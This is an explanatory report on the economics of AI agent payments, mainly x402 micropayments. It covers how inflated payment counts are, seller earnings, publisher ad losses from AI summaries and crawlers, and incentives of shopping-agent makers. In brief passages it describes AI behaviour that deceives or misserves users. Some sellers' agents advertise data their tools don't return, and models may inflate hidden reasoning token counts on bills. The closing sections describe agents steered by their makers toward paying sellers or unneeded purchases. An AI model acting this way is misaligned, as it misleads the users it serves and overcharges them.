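Buying requests in bulk by card costs about as little per request as paying for each one through x402. If an x402 payment costs 0.2 cents, the card is cheaper once an agent makes more than about 270 requests to the same seller. So x402 mainly helps with sellers that an agent uses once or rarely.

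MPP, a rival to x402, offers sessions for customers who buy more often. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* explains that a session needs two blockchain transactions, one to open it and one to settle, however many payments the agent makes in between. At Base's rates, the fees for a session of 1,000 requests would come to less than a thousandth of a cent per request.

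### Deciding costs something too

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* attributes the failure of small payments on the early web to fixed card fees, which left websites dependent on advertising. An older argument is that deciding on each payment tired people out. In *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* (1999), the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that the effort of judging whether something is worth its price limits how small a payment can usefully be. Clay Shirky's *The Case Against Micropayments* (2000) added that people would rather pay a flat fee, or use something free, than decide every time.

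If Ana needs six seconds to decide whether a price history is worth 3 cents, the decision costs her 2 cents of her time. A standing authorization can reduce that cost, but a cheaper payment system can't. Suppose she lets her agent spend up to $5 a month on data and at most 10 cents per request. Writing the authorization takes five minutes, or $1 of her time, which comes to 0.6 cents for each of the 166 requests that $5 will buy at 3 cents each. The cost per request falls if the authorization runs for longer.

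Several payment services now include spending limits. According to *Dune Digest 051* (Armani, 2026), an agent using MPP authorizes a spending limit when it opens a session. *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business has added budget and time controls to its agent payment service.

The agent still has to decide whether to buy. If it uses 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) to do so, at $10 per million tokens, the decision costs 1 cent, a third of the price of the data. It may also decide badly, and a $5 limit doesn't prevent it from buying 166 price histories that Ana has no use for.

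### One x402 payment, step by step

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, describe the protocol in detail. For Ana's 3-cent purchase, it works roughly as follows:

1. Ana puts $5 in a wallet that her agent controls. The wallet holds USDC, a digital token that its issuer, Circle, exchanges for dollars.
2. The agent requests the price history. The seller's server replies with the error code 402 and its terms: 3 cents in USDC, to a given address on Base.
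3. The agent compares the price with its limits, signs a payment authorization and repeats the request with the signature attached. The signature fixes the amount, the recipient, an expiry time and a one-time number, so that nobody can collect the payment twice.
4. The server passes the signature to a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The facilitator checks that the signature is valid and that the wallet holds enough money.
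5. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The 3 cents move from Ana's wallet to the seller's, which completes one settlement.
6. The server sends the price history, either before or after the settlement.

The facilitator can't change the amount or the recipient, because Ana's agent signed both. The order of settlement and delivery matters more. A seller that sends the data before the payment settles may never receive the 3 cents, and a buyer whose payment settles first may never receive the data. The blockchain records only the payment, so it can't show whether the data was delivered.

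Version 2 of x402, an open protocol for payment per call, lets an agent return to a seller without making a new blockchain payment for every request. According to the digital-asset firm Galaxy, sellers can use it to offer subscriptions, prepaid access and billing by usage. The protocol therefore now supports most of the arrangements already available with API keys, but doesn't require the buyer to have an account.

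### Who is paying whom

The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted over 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that more than 87% of these payments were for less than 10 cents. However, an earlier Chainalysis report, summarized in Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*, found that payments of $1 or more made up 95% of the value.

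Ling, Zhou and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, in the 280 days to June 23, 2026. They counted USDC transfers that carried the mark of a signed authorization and came from one of 30 known facilitators. At the average pace of early 2026, about 145,500 payments a day, their total would have passed 150 million by the end of September. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gives Chainalysis's figure for that date as 138.5 million, so Chainalysis presumably uses a narrower rule.

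A payment count can't distinguish a customer from a company paying itself. Ling and colleagues therefore traced where each wallet got its money and where the recipient sent it afterwards. They grouped wallets that had the same unusual source of funds, or whose addresses had matching endings that were very unlikely to arise by chance. They then sorted the payments:

- A payment is fictitious if a wallet pays itself, or if it belongs to a group that no money ever leaves.
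- It is internal if the payer and the recipient belong to the same group, but some money does leave that group.
- All other payments are unattributed, meaning that the recipient is outside any group the researchers could link to the payer.

| | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21% | $23.9 million | 54% |
| Internal | 64% | $7.4 million | 17% |
| Unattributed | 15% | $12.8 million | 29% |

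Three wallets account for most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and all stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal group, one funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address received $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the funder. The whole operation used up about $6,900.

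Operators can gain from this because public rankings order services by number of payments, and facilitators have covered the network fees. When the largest facilitator introduced a charge per settlement on January 1, 2026, daily payments fell by about 684,000. But some of the big groups were winding down that month, so the charge may not explain the whole fall.

An internal payment can be honest. A company with a popular service could manage wallets for thousands of real users and fund them all from one account. But those payments are the company's own bookkeeping, like transfers between departments, and can't show how many independent customers it has.

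### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

Removing only the fictitious payments leaves $20.3 million, the most that independent trade could have been worth. Removing the internal payments too leaves $12.8 million. Of this, $187,861 went to services listed in Coinbase's public catalog, the part that Ling and colleagues can connect to an identifiable seller. Independent trade was therefore worth between $670 and $72,000 a day. Nine months of trade at the top of that range would be worth about as much as agents spent through Stripe in the four days from Black Friday to Cyber Monday.

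The true figure could easily be well above $187,861, because a legitimate seller doesn't have to appear in the catalog. That lower bound could also be too high, because the researchers found no link between those payers and sellers but can't rule one out. They also trained models to recognize wallets that behave like manufactured traffic, and these flagged 88% of the unattributed payers. That is weaker evidence than the tracing, since the models learned from human judgments of what fake traffic looks like, and real agents also make small, regular payments.

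Using Chainalysis's data on wallets, Grigera Naón reports that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. About 90% of the wallets that qualified for the comparison received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. She takes this as a sign that developers are paying for ongoing tasks, but a script that funds hundreds of wallets to raise a service's ranking would produce the same pattern. In Ling and colleagues' data, only about 2% of wallets in the fictitious and internal groups were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all wallets.

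### How much of the trade comes from agents

Even a genuine customer may not be an AI agent, because an ordinary script can also pay through x402. *Who's Actually Paying?*, which Hodge (2026) wrote for TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis firm, estimates the agents' share of payments. Hodge started with $52.7 million that had passed through known facilitators on three blockchains since May 2025. He removed payments that people made to themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million.

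Hodge then applied two tests:

- The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. Such payers made up 7.5% of the screened trade, or about $1.9 million.
- The strict test also requires this pattern to last for months, and the payer must either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. Only 0.6% passed, or about $154,000.

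The requirement that payments vary in size probably excludes many real agents. A data company that charges 3 cents per request will receive identical payments from every customer, and Hodge acknowledges that his test would classify an agent with one regular supplier as a script.

The registry adds little to the strict test. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied it on three blockchains and found that only 3–15% of registered agents had a valid file with a working service. Registration therefore doesn't show that an agent exists, and real agents don't have to register.

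Hodge's first three screens may also let through too much. A group of 337 wallets controlled by one operator passes a test that requires ten buyers, unless someone traces where the wallets got their money. That may be one reason his figure of $25.6 million is higher than Ling and colleagues' $20.3 million, though his also covers more blockchains and a longer period.

Visa and the data company Artemis took a simpler approach. They removed the payments they could identify as tests or wash trading (paying oneself or an accomplice) and counted 109.6 million payments worth $15.0 million up to April 21, 2026. A month earlier, Armani had put the unfiltered totals at about 144 million payments and $35 million. Artemis seems to have removed roughly a quarter of the payments and over half of the value, close to what Ling and colleagues classify as fictitious. If so, Visa's figure still includes most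 of the internal payments.

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things:

| What the figure measures | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All money through x402 on three blockchains | $52.7 million | Hodge |
| The same, without self-payments, bulk payers and sellers with few buyers | $25.6 million | Hodge |
| Payments on Base that are not provably fictitious | $20.3 million | Ling and colleagues |
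| Payments from wallets that behave like agents | $154,000 to $1.9 million | Hodge |
| Payments on Base from apparently unrelated payers to listed services | $187,861 | Ling and colleagues |

Bitquery's total of $2.6 billion for August 2026 alone differs from the other figures because it includes every stablecoin payment on five blockchains that uses the same kind of signature as x402. Nearly nine-tenths of the money went through one contract that people use to move dollars between blockchains. Two repeating loops made up 83% of the small payments that Bitquery classes as agent payments, leaving about 2.2 million other payments a month across four blockchains.

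One of those loops is a wallet on Base that paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days, about three times a second. The payments came in 183,820 different amounts, as one would expect if the supplier charged by usage. The wallet could therefore belong to a real customer, or to a company paying itself, and Bitquery can't tell which.

Payment counts will become even less informative as sessions become more common. The widely used dataset documented in Dune's *Agentic payments* counts each blockchain settlement as one payment. An agent that pays for 1,000 requests separately would add 1,000 to that count, while one that makes the same requests in a session would add almost nothing.

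### What sellers earn, and from what

In June 2026, Coinbase's catalog listed 25,163 services that accepted payment on Base. The number of working businesses behind them was far smaller:

- The services led to only 811 different recipients. Two of these had published 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them.
- Of the 811 recipients, 624 had ever received a payment, and the median among them had earned $3.96 in total.
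- Only 249 had ever taken $10 or more, and 97 had taken $100 or more.

Ling and colleagues also contacted the 910 web hosts behind the listings, and only 52% replied with a valid request for payment.

Bitquery looked at all 54,383 addresses on Base that took a payment in August, whether or not they appeared in the catalog. The median address received $2.50 that month, the price of about 83 requests at 3 cents each. Fewer than 6% of July's sellers took any payment in August. But about three-quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers that had received at least ten payments in July were still trading in August, as were 97% of those that had received 1,000 or more. It seems that most sellers are abandoned experiments and that a small group has regular buyers.

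Such low earnings don't show that agents won't pay for data, because established companies can keep selling through accounts and API keys, and few have much reason to change yet. In November, *x402 Leads the Market for Agents* (2026) counted 124 providers under the x402 tag in a large directory of APIs. One established business, the analytics company Dune, now sells to agents without an account, at 5 cents per credit through MPP.

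Language model output is the largest category of purchase, ahead of data and search, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which summarizes Chainalysis's report. An agent might pay 2 cents for an answer from a stronger model, or 8 cents for a piece of code. Security checks of code were unexpectedly popular, and about 90% of the payments for them came from Chinese wallets.

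Hodge finds a less stable mix among the merchants he could identify. Speculation dominated in late 2025, and much of it was consistent with people paying to create meme coins. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went through a single payment contract, and AI services returned only mid-year. Both breakdowns depend on recognizing the recipient, and most of the unattributed money that Ling and colleagues traced went to recipients they couldn't name.

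### Pricing for customers that can leave after every call

Suppose two companies sell the same price histories. Each spends $3,000 a month collecting the data and 0.1 cents answering each request. Agents make 200,000 requests a month in total. If both companies charge 4 cents a request and split the requests equally, each has $3,900 a month left after the cost of answering them, and a profit of $900 after the cost of collecting the data.

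If every agent checks both prices before every call, a company that drops its price to 3.9 cents gets all 200,000 requests and makes a profit of $4,600. Since both companies have already paid for the data, each does better by undercutting the other than by losing all its customers, as long as the price is above 0.1 cents. At 0.1 cents, both lose $3,000 a month, so one will eventually stop collecting the data or start collecting something different.

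Switching isn't quite free, however. An agent has to read the new seller's documentation, send a trial request and check the answer. If this takes 5 cents' worth of computing and the agent has n requests left to make, the most that a seller can charge above the price of an equally good rival is

extra price per request = 5 cents ÷ n

A seller can charge an agent with one request left to make up to 5 cents more than its rival does, but an agent with 1,000 left will switch over a difference of 0.005 cents per request. Sellers should therefore charge heavy users less per request than occasional customers. The data company could charge 3 cents for a single price history and $20 for 1,000. An agent that expects to need more than 667 price histories would save money by buying the 1,000, and would then have little reason to look elsewhere until it had used them.

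Sellers who want new customers should also make their service cheap to test. *x402 Leads the Market for Agents* found that almost none of the x402 providers offer test payments, so an agent has to spend real money to find out whether a new seller's service works. This protects sellers that already have customers and makes it harder for others to win any.

So far, there is little evidence that agents switch between sellers. Among the 40 busiest recipients on Base, a typical pair had no paying wallets in common. On another blockchain, Solana, 95% of wallets sent at least 90% of their payments to one recipient. Much of this is probably due to single operators running many wallets, so it is weak evidence of how real customers will behave. But a seller setting prices today has more reason to worry about finding customers than about losing them to a rival between requests.

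A company can also avoid the price war by selling something its rivals don't have, such as more up-to-date price data or its own measurements. It still has to convince agents that its product is different, and a good description won't be enough, because some sellers' agents have advertised data that their tools don't return.

### Paying for work that the buyer can't see

A buyer can check fairly easily whether a price history arrived. A language model's bill is harder to check, because providers often charge for hidden "thinking" as well as for the answer. Suppose Ana's agent receives an answer of 200 tokens and a bill for 5,000, at $10 per million. It pays 5 cents. If the model used only 2,000 tokens, the agent should have paid 2 cents, but the answer would look the same.

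Charging only for the visible answer doesn't solve this, because some short answers require a lot of hidden reasoning. A seller that charges a flat 3 cents per answer loses money on difficult questions, and can save money by having the model do less reasoning than a question needs. In their analysis of x402's security, Ling and colleagues prove that no pricing rule based only on the output can both be fair to honest users and limit the effect of inflated hidden token counts. They mention an auditing method that catches 94.7% of false counts, but it needs the seller's cooperation or some other access to the model's work.

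x402 has an option for metered services, in which the buyer signs a maximum and the seller takes only what the usage costs. It limits Ana's loss but leaves the seller to report the usage. Hardly anyone has adopted it. Of the 259 listings in Coinbase's catalog that offered it, 185 came from one address that had never received a payment.

Refunds work poorly for such small amounts, since reading one complaint would cost a seller more than the 3 cents in dispute. Merchants using an escrow service on Base refunded only 70 of about 168,500 payments in August, according to Bitquery. But the average payment through the service's main processor was about $32, so the low refund rate shows little about how satisfied buyers are with cheap data.

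Public ratings of agents aren't yet reliable. Xiong and colleagues found that faking or destroying an agent's reputation in the registry cost a median of 0.27 cents on Base. About 91% of the reviewers there behaved like coordinated fake accounts, and removing their reviews left 87% of the rated agents with no valid feedback.

An agent can do some of the checking itself by occasionally buying the same answer from a second company. If it does this for one request in 20, at 3 cents each, the checks add an average of 0.15 cents to the cost of a request. If a seller gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, the chance of catching no wrong answers in 600 requests, with 30 checks, is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This works for prices or weather readings, where two honest sellers should agree, but much less well for a model's reasoning, because two honest sellers' models can give different answers and use very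 different amounts of reasoning to reach them.

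## What happens to content paid for by advertising?

A price history costs 3 cents, but most of the pages that a shopping agent reads have no price at all. Reviews, news and recipes are free because advertisers pay for them, and advertisers pay to reach people. If Ana reads a review of headphones on a free website, the site earns money from her visit in these steps:

1. Her browser loads the page, and the site offers its ad spaces to advertisers, usually in an automatic auction that takes a fraction of a second.
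2. An ad appears on her screen. This counts as an impression, and the advertiser pays for it. If a thousand page views bring in $10, hers is worth 1 cent.
3. She may click on the ad. Some advertisers pay only for clicks.
4. She may buy something she wasn't looking for, such as a travel case. Advertisers keep bidding because enough people do.

If Ana's agent reads the review for her, it may fetch only the page's underlying text, in which case the ads may never load (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*). An agent that uses a full browser may load them, but then an advertiser pays for an impression that no person saw. Stocker and Lehr (2025) argue in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that this devalues impressions and clicks. If agents account for a tenth of a site's views and advertisers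 can't tell which tenth, they will want to pay about 10% less for every view, including Ana's own. Advertisers may also lose impulse purchases, since an agent instructed to buy headphones shouldn't add a travel case.

### Three losses that people confuse

Publishers can lose money to AI in several ways, which call for different remedies:

- **Replaced visits.** Ana asks a search engine which headphones are best and reads an AI answer based on the review. She never opens the review, so the site loses a page view.
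- **Training.** An AI company copies the review to train a model. The site loses no visit at that moment, but it pays to serve the page and gets nothing for the use of its work.
- **Agents that read and buy elsewhere.** Ana's agent opens the review, picks a pair and orders it directly from a shop. The site loses the page view and any commission on the sale.

### What the traffic figures measure

The best evidence is about AI summaries replacing visits to publishers' sites. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a two-week experiment with 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension. For a random group, the extension hid AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Overviews came up in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the extension hid the Overview and 0.38 when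 it didn't, a 38% drop. Publishers therefore lost visits, while clicks on Google's sponsored links didn't change. People without Overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

If searches with and without Overviews would otherwise bring equal numbers of clicks, total clicks fall by 42% × 38%, or 16%.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied the US launch of Overviews in May 2024, using about 500,000 Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German. Average search traffic to the English versions fell 15.7% after the launch. But traffic to the German versions fell 10.8%, and most of their readers didn't have Overviews yet. The effect of Overviews is the difference between the two:

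(1 − 0.157) ÷ (1 − 0.108) ≈ 0.945, a fall of about 5.5%

A comparison with French Wikipedia gives a 4.8% fall in English Wikipedia's traffic due to Overviews. Using the English figures alone would have overstated the fall almost threefold. But only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If Overviews affected only those readers, their visits fell by 12–14%, which is close to the 16% from the experiment.

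Industry figures are much higher. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chartbeat found Google sent 40% fewer visitors to hundreds of publishers in July 2026 than a year earlier. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* describes a survey of 280 media leaders, who had expected a 43% fall in search traffic over three years.

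Chartbeat's figure includes every cause of lost visits from Google. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google also changed its ranking rules in August 2024, and that visits from people going straight to news sites were falling too. *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) concludes that AI isn't the root cause. However, these direct visits grew in the data described in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026), so the decline in loyal readers may not be general. AI could also be doing more damage than the experiment suggests. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's chat version of search, and those who kept using it visited publishers much less, but this evidence is weaker because many people dropped out of the group.

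Search traffic has fallen most sharply for small publishers. Over two years, search referrals fell 60% for publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views and 22% for those with more than 100,000, Search Engine Land reports. Chatbots don't make up for the loss, since they bring in less than 1% of publishers' page views, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).

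A publisher's revenue can fall much less than its search traffic. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, said in November 2025 that 35% of its revenue depended on traffic and that half of this came from search, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. A year later it reported about 37% fewer visitors from Google's unpaid results, according to Southern (2026), in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*. If 17.5% of revenue depended on search, losing 37% of that would reduce total revenue by 6.5%. The company's revenue from advertising and performance marketing fell 6.0% in the second quarter of 2026, to $182 million, according to PPC Land. Some smaller publishers lost far more. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) mentions the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its ad revenue, and a travel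 blog that closed after losing 90% of its traffic.

Evidence on training consists mostly of crawl counts. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for over 20% of the web. Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 for every visitor OpenAI sent and Anthropic's fetched 73,000 for every visitor Anthropic sent. A publisher that earns 1 cent per human view wouldn't lose $730 when a crawler fetches 73,000 pages, because people wouldn't have made those visits.

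Nobody seems to have measured how much review sites lose when agents read their reviews but buy without using their links. The loss must still be small, because agents account for only roughly 0.05% of online spending. If a site earned $1 million a year from purchases made through its links, and agents made that share of the purchases without using the links, the site would lose about $500 a year.

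| Measurement | Result | Loss that it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen's experiment | 38% fewer clicks when an Overview appears | Replaced visits only |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's comparison | About 5% less search traffic to English Wikipedia | Replaced visits only |
| Chartbeat's count, from Abu-Fadel | 40% fewer visits from Google in a year | Replaced visits, mixed with other causes |
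| Ziff Davis's accounts, from PPC Land | 6.0% less advertising and performance marketing revenue | Any of the three, mixed with other causes |
| Cloudflare's crawl counts, from Bandara and colleagues | 14 to 73,000 pages fetched per visitor sent | Crawling, including for training, but no lost visits |

### Commissions on reviews

Many review sites earn more from affiliate commissions than from ads. If Ana clicks a tagged link in the review and buys the headphones for $120, the shop might pay the site 4%, or $4.80, which is as much as the site earns from ads on 480 page views. If one reader in 50 buys this way, the average reader brings in 9.6 cents in commissions and 1 cent from ads.

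Some review sites earn a commission when a reader follows their link to a shop and buys something. An agent can read the review and then order from whichever shop is cheapest, without using the link. The agent could easily follow the link or tell the shop which review it relied on, but the shop would still have little reason to pay. The shop pays the commission to win a customer who might have gone elsewhere, and if the agent compares every shop anyway, the link no longer affects where the customer buys.

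The review may still decide which headphones she buys, so the manufacturer gains more from it than the shop does. A site that depends on manufacturers' money has a reason to praise their products, though. (Shops' commissions also reward positive reviews, but a shop that sells every brand doesn't mind which one the site recommends.)

Public accounts rarely show how affiliate income is changing. Ziff Davis, for example, reports advertising and performance marketing as one figure.

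### Ads that shops sell on their own sites

Retailers also sell advertising, mostly as sponsored listings in their search results. Amazon reported $56 billion in advertising revenue for 2024 in its annual report. These ads could hold their value better than ads on a news site when AI agents do the buying, because a good position on the page influences many agents as well as people.

Estimates from ACES, the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built, suggest roughly how an ad would affect an agent's choice. If Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product in the bottom row 10% of the time, moving it to the top row multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 3.4, while a "Sponsored" label multiplies them by 0.88. Together, these changes would raise its chance of being chosen to about 25%, so the brand should be willing to pay for the ad. A retailer could even sell the first place in a plain text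 list, since that position also helped.

Ads that buy a higher place in a list stop working if agents sort the whole list themselves, or if better models stop favoring items because of their position. Ads for impulse purchases have a worse outlook. If Ana authorizes her agent to buy only coffee, oat milk and dishwasher tablets, no brand can pay the supermarket to tempt her with chocolate.

Suppose the supermarket makes 2 cents of profit on each dollar of groceries and another cent from ads. A customer whose agent ignores the ads earns it a third less profit. To make up for that, the supermarket would have to raise its prices by about 1%, or 8 cents on an $8 bag of coffee. It could also turn outside agents away, as Amazon does with Muse.

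### What an agent would have to pay per page

A site that earns $10 per thousand views needs 1 cent from an agent's visit if that visit replaces one view. But agents don't read the way people do. Pattison and colleagues heard from platforms that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. The price per page that makes up for lost advertising is therefore

1 cent × (page views the agent replaces ÷ pages it fetches)

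| Pages Ana would have read | Pages the agent fetches | Break-even price per page | Agent's bill at 1 cent per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 cents | 5 cents |
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 cents | 20 cents |
| 4 | 20 | 0.2 cents | 20 cents |
| 0 | 20 | Nothing | 20 cents |

If all sites charge 1 cent per page, an agent that fetches 20 pages pays 20 times what the sites would have earned from Ana reading one. The agent would probably read fewer pages in response, and might then choose worse headphones. Sites could charge 0.05 cents per page and still earn as much as they would have from Ana, but the network fee for a single x402 payment is at least 0.1 cents, or twice the price of the page. Prices this low therefore require a way to combine many payments into one.

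The last row covers questions that Ana would never have researched herself. The site loses no advertising revenue on these, so any payment above the cost of serving the pages is a gain.

When an agent replaces a human reader, a review site loses more in commissions than in advertising. If the reader was worth 10.6 cents in ads and commissions, and the site recovers only 1 cent, it loses over 90% of its income from that reader.

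### Charging for crawls, uses and licenses

Cloudflare was one of the first large companies to offer publishers a way to charge AI crawlers, with a system announced in *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) that lets a site set its own price. A year later, Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* explained that the company was moving to what it calls Pay Per Use because an AI company may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. For example, if an AI company pays 1 cent to fetch a review and uses it in 10,000 answers that each replace a visit worth 1 cent, the publisher gains 1 cent and loses $100.

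Under the new system, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its results, and You.com lets agents buy specific premium articles on demand. Conroy calls this an experiment and gives no figures for what publishers have earned under either the old system or the new one. He doesn't name Google as a partner, though its answers account for the best-documented losses.

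Several other ways to pay are available or planned:

- **Machine-readable licenses.** RSL (Really Simple Licensing), launched in September 2025, lets a site publish its terms in a form that crawlers can read, such as a fee per crawl or per answer. Reddit and Yahoo were early supporters. But a license doesn't stop a crawler that ignores it, and no AI company seems to have reported paying a publisher under RSL.
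- **Direct deals.** Publishers and AI companies signed more than 50 major licensing agreements in a year, by a Cloudflare count that IT Brief New Zealand reports. Pattison and colleagues cite a deal in which Meta pays News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, up to $50 million a year. At 1 cent a view, that equals 5 billion page views.
- **Payment at the moment of use.** An agent could pay for an article through x402, as it would for a price history. Cloudflare has proposed a version with deferred payment, which could avoid a separate network fee for every page.

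Only the direct deals are known to have produced large sums, and they mostly help large publishers. Agarwal and Sen warn that small publishers lack the bargaining power to get them, and those are the publishers that have lost the largest share of their search traffic. A license fee also doesn't replace the full value of a visit, since some visitors subscribe or come back later. Opting out of Overviews doesn't help much either, because Google can still answer the question from other sites, and the answer still keeps people from clicking.

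### Does an agent owe what its user would owe?

Bandara and colleagues propose that an agent should have the same rights and obligations as the person it represents. If Ana can read a page for free, so can her agent. If she subscribes to a newspaper, her agent can use the subscription. New kinds of payment are needed only for uses with no human equivalent, such as a company copying a whole site for training or one system answering questions for millions of people.

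This works well for subscriptions, and for sites like Wikipedia that carry no ads. It works badly for content paid for by advertising, because the site can show Ana an ad when she reads a free page herself but not when her agent reads it. Bandara and colleagues' sample policy lets a personal agent read 100,000 tokens a day for free. At 1,000 tokens per article, that is 100 articles, which would bring in $1 of advertising if people read them.

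One proposal is for a page to carry its ads as data, which the agent would show to its user. An assistant's maker may prefer to sell its own ads, so the proposal may need a rule like those that make cable companies carry local television channels. Even then, the idea suits assisted purchases better than delegated ones, because when Ana's agent buys coffee on Thursday without asking, she sees only a receipt.

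One proposal is to price paid content per token. A publisher that wants 1 cent for a 1,000-token article would charge $10 per million tokens. This is simple to bill, but a publisher would earn twice as much for a review padded to twice the length.

Pattison and colleagues start from the user's interests and argue that people should normally be able to send an agent to any site they may visit themselves. A site should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, such as overloaded servers or fraud. Lost advertising revenue may not count as such harm. They argue mainly by analogy with ad blockers: the law lets people decide how their browser displays a page, and an agent that skips the ads does much the same thing.

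The analogy with ad blockers has two weaknesses. A site can survive on advertising when some readers block ads, as long as enough others see them, but not if nearly everyone sends an agent. And although people are allowed to use ad blockers, websites are also allowed to refuse to show them the page, and many do.

Pattison and colleagues want publishers to earn money, and expect agents to make small payments because an agent can judge for its user whether an article is worth the fee. But a site can collect a fee only if it can turn away agents that don't pay. If it may restrict agents to recover its server costs but not its lost advertising revenue, it can charge for serving a headphone review but not for the work of testing the headphones.

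### Will agents choose free pages instead?

Even if sites can charge, agents may read something else. Suppose a careful test of ten pairs of headphones costs $2,000 to produce. At 10 cents a read, the site needs 20,000 paying agents to cover that cost. If the test lowers a buyer's chance of wasting $120 on the wrong pair from 10% to 8%, it is worth $2.40 to her, so her agent should pay the 10 cents.

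Charging agents for access may not bring in enough money to sustain independent product reviews. An agent can't judge a product test before paying for it, and a free page that an AI wrote from the product specifications may look just as thorough. Other sites can also report the results for free, because copyright protects the wording of a review but not the facts in it. Manufacturers will always provide free information about their own products, since they profit when an agent relies on it. If independent reviews disappear, agents will depend more on text that sellers wrote.

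Agents may already be missing some of the better sources. By late 2023, 48% of major news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to Reuters Institute research cited by Abu-Fadel. Bandara and colleagues worry that AI systems will write pages from other AI-written pages, with less and less of the content based on anything a person has checked. They propose labeling each page with who commissioned it and how closely a person supervised it. This would help an agent recognize a manufacturer's page, but it wouldn't fund independent tests.

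The objection is strongest for facts that many sites publish, such as a product's weight or battery size. One free source is enough for those, so their price will fall toward zero. The objection is weaker for original testing, where a company that runs shopping agents could check whether the results are worth paying for. It could buy the test results for half of its users' headphone purchases and compare return rates between the two halves. If the results cost 10 cents per purchase and lowered the return rate from 10% to 8%, the company would pay $5 for each return avoided.

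## Whom does a shopping agent serve when sellers pay its maker?

A company that runs shopping agents will pay for good product tests only if it earns more when its users choose better headphones. Whether it does depends on where its money comes from:

| Maker's income | What brings in more of it | What could go wrong for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription from users | Keeping users, at low cost | The agent checks two shops, not ten |
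| Flat fee per order, from sellers | More orders | It splits orders or buys things she doesn't need |
| Same percentage from every seller | More spending | It picks expensive products |
| Percentage from some sellers only | Orders from those sellers | It passes over a better offer |
| Advertising | Sales for advertisers | It talks up advertisers' products |
| Sales of its own goods | Orders from its own shop | It leaves out rival shops |

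The big four consumer companies use different mixes of these:

- Meta's Muse is free unless users want more tokens or a more advanced model. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, whose report gives no rate.
- OpenAI sells subscriptions and began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, with a promise that they wouldn't influence its answers. Under Instant Checkout, which it has since removed, merchants paid a small fee per sale. OpenAI said it wouldn't prefer their products, but also that it would consider whether a merchant offered Instant Checkout when several sold the same item.
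- Google earns most of its money from advertising. It dropped its commission on purchases through its own checkout in 2020, and in January 2026 it announced a test of ads that offer discounts to people shopping in AI Mode.
- Amazon sells its own goods, sells ads, and typically takes 8–15% of the price when another company sells through its site.

Meta has the most at stake in fees. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in October that its apps earn several hundred dollars a year per American user, and that he expects Muse to earn more. Suppose the target is $300 and the fee is 5%. Muse's average purchase is a little over $200, so each order would bring in about $10, and a user would have to place 30 orders a year. If users order less often, Meta can raise the fee or get them to spend more.

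The sums are currently tiny. A 5% fee on the $20 million that agents spent through Stripe over the Black Friday weekend would have come to $1 million. Meta earned that much from advertising about every two minutes in the third quarter.

### A $5.50 commission that costs Ana $10

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone acts for another person who can't fully observe or control what they do. An AI agent may also serve the aims of model providers, advertisers or others without the user's knowledge. Stocker and Lehr call these parties shadow principals. Ana gives her agent its task, but its maker has already trained it, written its standing instructions and chosen its sources of information. Stocker and Lehr expect some companies to move advertising budgets from websites into AI development to gain this kind of influence. They explain how the conflict could arise but offer no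 measurements, so their essay doesn't show how common it is.

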